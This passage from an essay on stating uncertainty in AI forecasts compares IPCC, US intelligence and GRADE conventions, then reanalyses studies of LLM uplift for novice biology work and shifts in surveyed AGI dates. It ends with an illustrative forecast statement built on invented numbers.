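| The evidence raised the probability of the hypothesis | Whether the likelihood ratio is above 1 |
| The hypothesis is now more likely than not | Whether the posterior is above 50% |
| The effect is large | The estimated size and its range |
| The evidence is good | How researchers produced it, and whether independent work agrees |

The AI 2050 study mixed up several kinds of claim when it called the direction clear for a hypothesis with a probability of 36% and an interval almost 49 percentage points wide. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and medical reviewers have official rules for keeping such claims separate.

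### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments, and its many authors need a common way to describe uncertainty. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives them two scales.

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as low, medium or high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams with the same ratings may choose different confidence levels. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80%.

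Each term on the likelihood scale stands for a range of probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. They can use belief and plausibility to express a similar distinction between an even chance and ignorance in numbers.

The guidance also has a ladder of six levels of knowledge, each with its own way of reporting:

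| What the authors know about a quantity | What they should report |
|---|---|
| A. Too little to measure it or explain what determines it | Ratings of evidence and agreement, but no confidence level |
| B. Its sign, but hardly its size | Confidence, if possible |
| C. Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| D. A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
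| E. A probability | The probability |
| F. A full probability distribution | The distribution or a set of percentiles |

At level B, authors should also explain how far they can rule out a change in the opposite direction. At level A, if the change could be positive or negative, they should describe the conditions for each. At levels E and F, they should already have high or very high confidence.

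Under these rules, a forecaster should not publish the worked calculation's 60% for Gradual change, because she can't have high confidence in likelihoods that a colleague could reasonably halve or double. She could report at level B that the probability rose from 40%, since Gradual change gained at every combination of weights. Rapid change would be at level A, so she would have to say when its probability rises and when it falls.

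That is good advice for Rapid change. But if forecasters strictly followed the rule about high confidence, they would publish hardly any probabilities about AI, and readers could no longer catch contradictions like the one in Hickman's example of an attack on the power grid. It seems better to publish each probability with its range and the assumption that matters most.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also recommend rating certainty about a cause and its effect separately. A forecaster may be fairly sure that growth would pass 4% if AI could do most office work by 2028, but very unsure whether AI will be able to. If she gives one rating for both together, readers can't tell which part she doubts.

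### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies follow a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It uses "likelihood" for the event and "confidence" for the basis of the analyst's judgement, such as the amount and quality of the source material. Its likelihood words differ from the IPCC's:

| Probability | IPCC's main scale | American intelligence |
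|---|---|---|
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 52% | About as likely as not | Roughly even chance |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |
| 97% | Very likely | Almost certain |

An intelligence analyst would call Gradual change "likely" at 60%, while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not" or, using an extra term the IPCC sometimes allows, "more likely than not". Anyone writing for both fields should give the number.

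The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A research brief from the US National Intelligence University (NIU) reports that senior readers were confused when assessments combined the two. "We have low confidence that growth will probably stay below 4%" could mean that growth will probably exceed 4%, or that the analyst has little evidence either way. Analysts can avoid this ambiguity by using two sentences: "Growth will probably stay below 4%. We have low confidence in this judgement because most productivity studies cover old models."

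Confidence levels are somewhat vague. NIU found that agencies' guidance always emphasized source quality most, but only some of it also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. An analyst should therefore give both the confidence level and the reason for it.

The directive has two other rules that would suit forecasts about AI. Analysts must explain how a judgement differs from their previous one, which amounts to reporting the direction of change. Where appropriate, they must also name developments that would alter the judgement.

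Some reports use likelihood words even when they don't estimate probabilities. The Government Office for Science assigns no probabilities to its June 2026 scenarios, yet it forecasts in its key findings that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. With no scale to define it, "likely" could mean 55% or 95%.

The same findings mention rapid and extensive adoption "in most futures". This phrase counts scenarios without weighting them by probability. The office chose its five scenarios to be diverse and to challenge policymakers, so there is no reason to think that each has a 20% chance.

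### Certainty about a threshold

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence on four levels, from high to very low. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) defines certainty as how sure reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, or within a chosen range. GRADE's older definition suggested that reviewers were rating their confidence in the estimate itself.

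In one of their examples, a treatment prevents strokes in 1.3% of patients, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 2.0%. If the treatment is cheap and safe, doctors might recommend it even if it reduced strokes by only 0.5 percentage points. The whole interval is above that threshold, so certainty is high. If the treatment also causes heart attacks in 0.5% of patients, doctors might want a reduction of at least 1 point. Part of the interval is below 1 point, so certainty is only moderate.

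If the errors are normal and there is no prior information, the same data give a probability of about 99% that the reduction exceeds 0.5 points and about 80% that it exceeds 1 point. A rating such as "high certainty" therefore has little meaning until the reviewer names the threshold.

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing one of two thresholds, either no effect or the smallest difference that patients would consider important. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers who choose no effect as the threshold have no reason to lower their rating for imprecision, and the same is true if they consider 5 deaths the smallest important difference. If they set it at 10 deaths, they should lower the rating by one level.

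Reviewers write that a treatment "improves" an outcome when certainty is high, "likely improves" it when certainty is moderate, and "may improve" it when certainty is low. They usually lower the rating by two levels when the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. For example, a lower dose of corticosteroids for vasculitis was associated with 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more, so the lower dose "may" reduce deaths.

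The boundaries of Slowdown and Rapid change are thresholds of this kind. A reviewer might have high certainty that AI raises productivity at all and very low certainty that it does so enough to push growth past 4% a year. Only the second rating helps the reviewer choose between Gradual change and Rapid change.

### Probability of direction and sign errors

The probability of direction measures how sure a researcher is about whether an effect is positive or negative. *Indices of Effect Existence and Significance in the Bayesian Framework* (Makowski, Ben-Shachar and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the share of the posterior distribution that has the same sign as the median. It runs from 50%, when the two directions are equally probable, to 100%.

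It corresponds closely to the p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance. *Illustrating Bayesian Indices of Effect Existence and Practical Significance in Anesthesiology Trials* gives the approximate relation:

two-sided p = 2 × (1 − probability of direction)

A probability of direction of 97.5% corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and 85.5% corresponds to 0.29. Two newspapers could therefore report the same data differently, one as "an 85% chance that the treatment works" and the other as "no significant effect".

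The probability of direction doesn't show how large an effect is, and a low value doesn't mean there is no effect. Makowski and colleagues simulated 36,000 datasets, half of them with no true effect. In that half, larger samples did not move the probability of direction towards any particular value. By the formula above, all values between 50% and 100% should then be about equally common, so roughly 29% of studies of a treatment with no effect would give a probability of at least 85.5% for one direction or the other.

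Makowski and colleagues also tested a measure that can support the absence of an important effect. The researcher chooses a range of effects too small to matter and calculates how much of the posterior lies within it. When there was no true effect, this measure did change as samples grew.

A sign error is an estimate that points in the opposite direction from the true effect. Statisticians usually calculate how often sign errors occur among statistically significant results, because those attract the most attention. Suppose an AI tool really saves programmers 2% of their time, and a study measures the saving with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Only about 8% of such studies would find a significant effect, and about 9% of those would find that the tool wastes time.

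The significant studies that get the direction right would still overstate the saving, because an estimate has to reach about 7.8 points, nearly four times the true saving, to be significant. If the standard error were 1 point, fewer than one significant result in 10,000 would have the wrong sign. For a related problem, Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to consider lowering the rating when small trials find an implausibly large effect, such as a fall in risk of more than 40%, even if the interval does not cross the threshold.

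### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Companies and governments worry that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Language models do well on written tests of biology, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus.

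The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The direction of this result is very fragile, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. Even if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, the AI group would still do worse in about 13% of trials this size.

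The result is still some evidence about the size of the effect. Given that nine people succeeded in all, a split of four and five is about 2.4 times as probable if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds of success. The split is only 1.2 times as probable if AI has no effect as if it raises the odds by 30%. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a large benefit and almost no evidence against a small one.

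The completion rate was 1.4 points lower with AI, with an approximate 95% interval from 9 points lower to 6 points higher. If five points is the smallest difference that matters, the interval includes important effects in both directions, so the GRADE certainty rating falls from high to low. In GRADE's wording, the conclusion would be that AI "may" make little or no difference to completion. Hong and colleagues write somewhat more firmly that the models "did not substantially increase" completion.

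Because so few people finished, the researchers later fitted a model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. If the model's prior gave positive and negative effects equal probability, the data favoured a positive effect by about 5.9 to 1.

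The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks, and a 77.8% probability that AI helps, even though the AI group did slightly worse on them. This is possible because the model draws on results from the other tasks and from each task separately. The cell-growing task probably contributed a lot, since 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

How sure one can be of a benefit depends on the threshold. The figures below after the first row are approximations, which assume that the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal distribution:

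| Claim about a typical task | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI raises the success rate | 85.5% |
| AI multiplies it by at least 1.25 | 63% |
| AI multiplies it by at least 1.5 | 41% |
| AI at least doubles it | 13% |

"AI probably helps novices" and "AI probably does not double their success rate" are both fair summaries, and a report that used only one would mislead its readers.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, because the same people attempted every step and nobody can complete a late step without the earlier ones. Treating them as independent coin tosses would therefore overstate the evidence, since the chance of the AI group leading on at least 21 would be about 1 in 180,000. The researchers instead treated progress through each task as a single outcome, and estimated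 the probability of a positive effect at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The quality of the evidence also depends on the question. As a test of mid-2025 AI models, this was a careful experiment. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, and the assessors did not know who was in which group. The main weakness was the trial's small size. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is also weaker because they chose its statistical model after the trial, although other statistical models gave similar results.

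The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, because both the models and people's skill with them are improving.

They also compared the results with forecasts by experts and superforecasters, who had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Both predictions were much too high, but their ratio of 2.25 lies within the trial's interval. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against the forecasters' view of how hard the work is than against their view of how much AI helps.

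*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on biology tasks that novices did at a computer. It describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. The direction is about as certain as a single study can make it, although AI made no clear difference on one test, which required long answers about virology.

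The two studies don't contradict each other, because answering questions about cells is different from keeping cells alive. Someone who reports the computer study as evidence about laboratory work should report lower certainty, even if the study's interval is narrow.

### Forecasts that moved earlier

Claims about direction are also common in summaries of expert opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AGI dates from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. It describes the methods as independent and the direction of the shift as robust, but notes that the size of the shift varies greatly.

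Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The second shift is much larger in years, but the two are similar as a share of the remaining wait. The wait fell from 38 years to 24 for the first and from 142 years to 93 for the second, a little over a third in each case. Both dates were earlier again in the next survey, with answers from December 2024.

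The direction in these surveys is therefore consistent, but the claim of independence is much harder to accept. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and impressed survey respondents, forecasters in prediction markets and the people who build models of AI progress. Forecasters can also read the surveys and the models before they answer.

Suppose each of the three methods alone favours earlier AGI by 2 to 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The dependence formula gives a combined ratio of only 2.2 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 for independent methods. The correlation is a guess, but three agreeing methods should get three times the weight of one only if it is close to zero.

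A shift in forecasts towards earlier AGI shows that forecasters have read recent evidence as favouring earlier dates, but not that their forecasts will keep moving in that direction. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. Extrapolating from past shifts therefore needs a separate argument, such as evidence that forecasters react too slowly.

The direction can also depend on the period. On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses Metaculus as an example of dates moving earlier. Both movements happened, but a summary covering several years can hide a reversal in the latest year.

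Even this reversal is ambiguous, because forecast dates tend to move later as time passes without AGI. If the chance of an event is the same every month, the median wait stays constant, so the median date moves eleven months later in eleven months without any news. If the Metaculus date moved by less than that, the expected wait became shorter even though the date moved later. A statement that forecasts "moved earlier" should therefore specify the period and whether it refers to the date or the wait.

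The surveys support a more modest version of the original claim, namely that AI researchers' median dates moved substantially earlier under two definitions between 2022 and the end of 2024. That claim would be at level B or C on the IPCC's ladder. Support from other methods strengthens it, but less than independent support would.

### A model statement

A good statement about the three example hypotheses has to cover a case in which the direction is clear for two of them and unclear for the third. It should begin with the priors, because readers can't tell which way a probability moved without knowing where it started. It should also give the evidence weight at which a conclusion reverses, so that readers who trust one kind of evidence less can work out what to conclude.

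The earlier sensitivity table gives the reversal points for Rapid change and Slowdown. The same calculation shows that Gradual change passes 50% when the mixed evidence has a weight of about 0.37 and the technical evidence has full weight.

The ranges in the statement below come from varying the weight of each kind of evidence between 0.5 and 1, and from applying each of the three rival readings of the conflict with both kinds at full weight. They are not 95% intervals, and more extreme assumptions would give results outside them. All the numbers are still the invented ones from the worked calculation.

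> Starting from 30% for Slowdown, 40% for Gradual change and 30% for Rapid change, the evidence up to late 2026 makes Gradual change more probable and Slowdown less probable. It does not settle whether Rapid change has become more or less probable. The central estimates for the period to the end of 2029 are 60% for Gradual change (range 43% to 66%), 27% for Rapid change (20% to 48%) and 13% for Slowdown (10% to 25%). Rapid change means average growth above 4% a year for at least two years, and these probabilities do not indicate how far above 4% growth would go. With the technical evidence at full weight, the probability of Rapid change falls if the mixed evidence has a weight above 0.84 and rises if the weight is lower. Gradual change is more likely than not if that weight is above 0.37. With the mixed evidence at full weight, Slowdown becomes more probable if the technical evidence has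 a weight below 0.32. Confidence is moderate that capabilities kept growing quickly up to late 2026, because several measures agree but share the same models. Confidence in the economic evidence is low, because most studies cover older models and few follow the effects as far as sales or profits. The likelihoods are one person's judgements. A clear rise in output at ordinary firms after AI takes over most research at a leading AI company would favour Rapid change, while continued ordinary growth after that would favour Gradual change.
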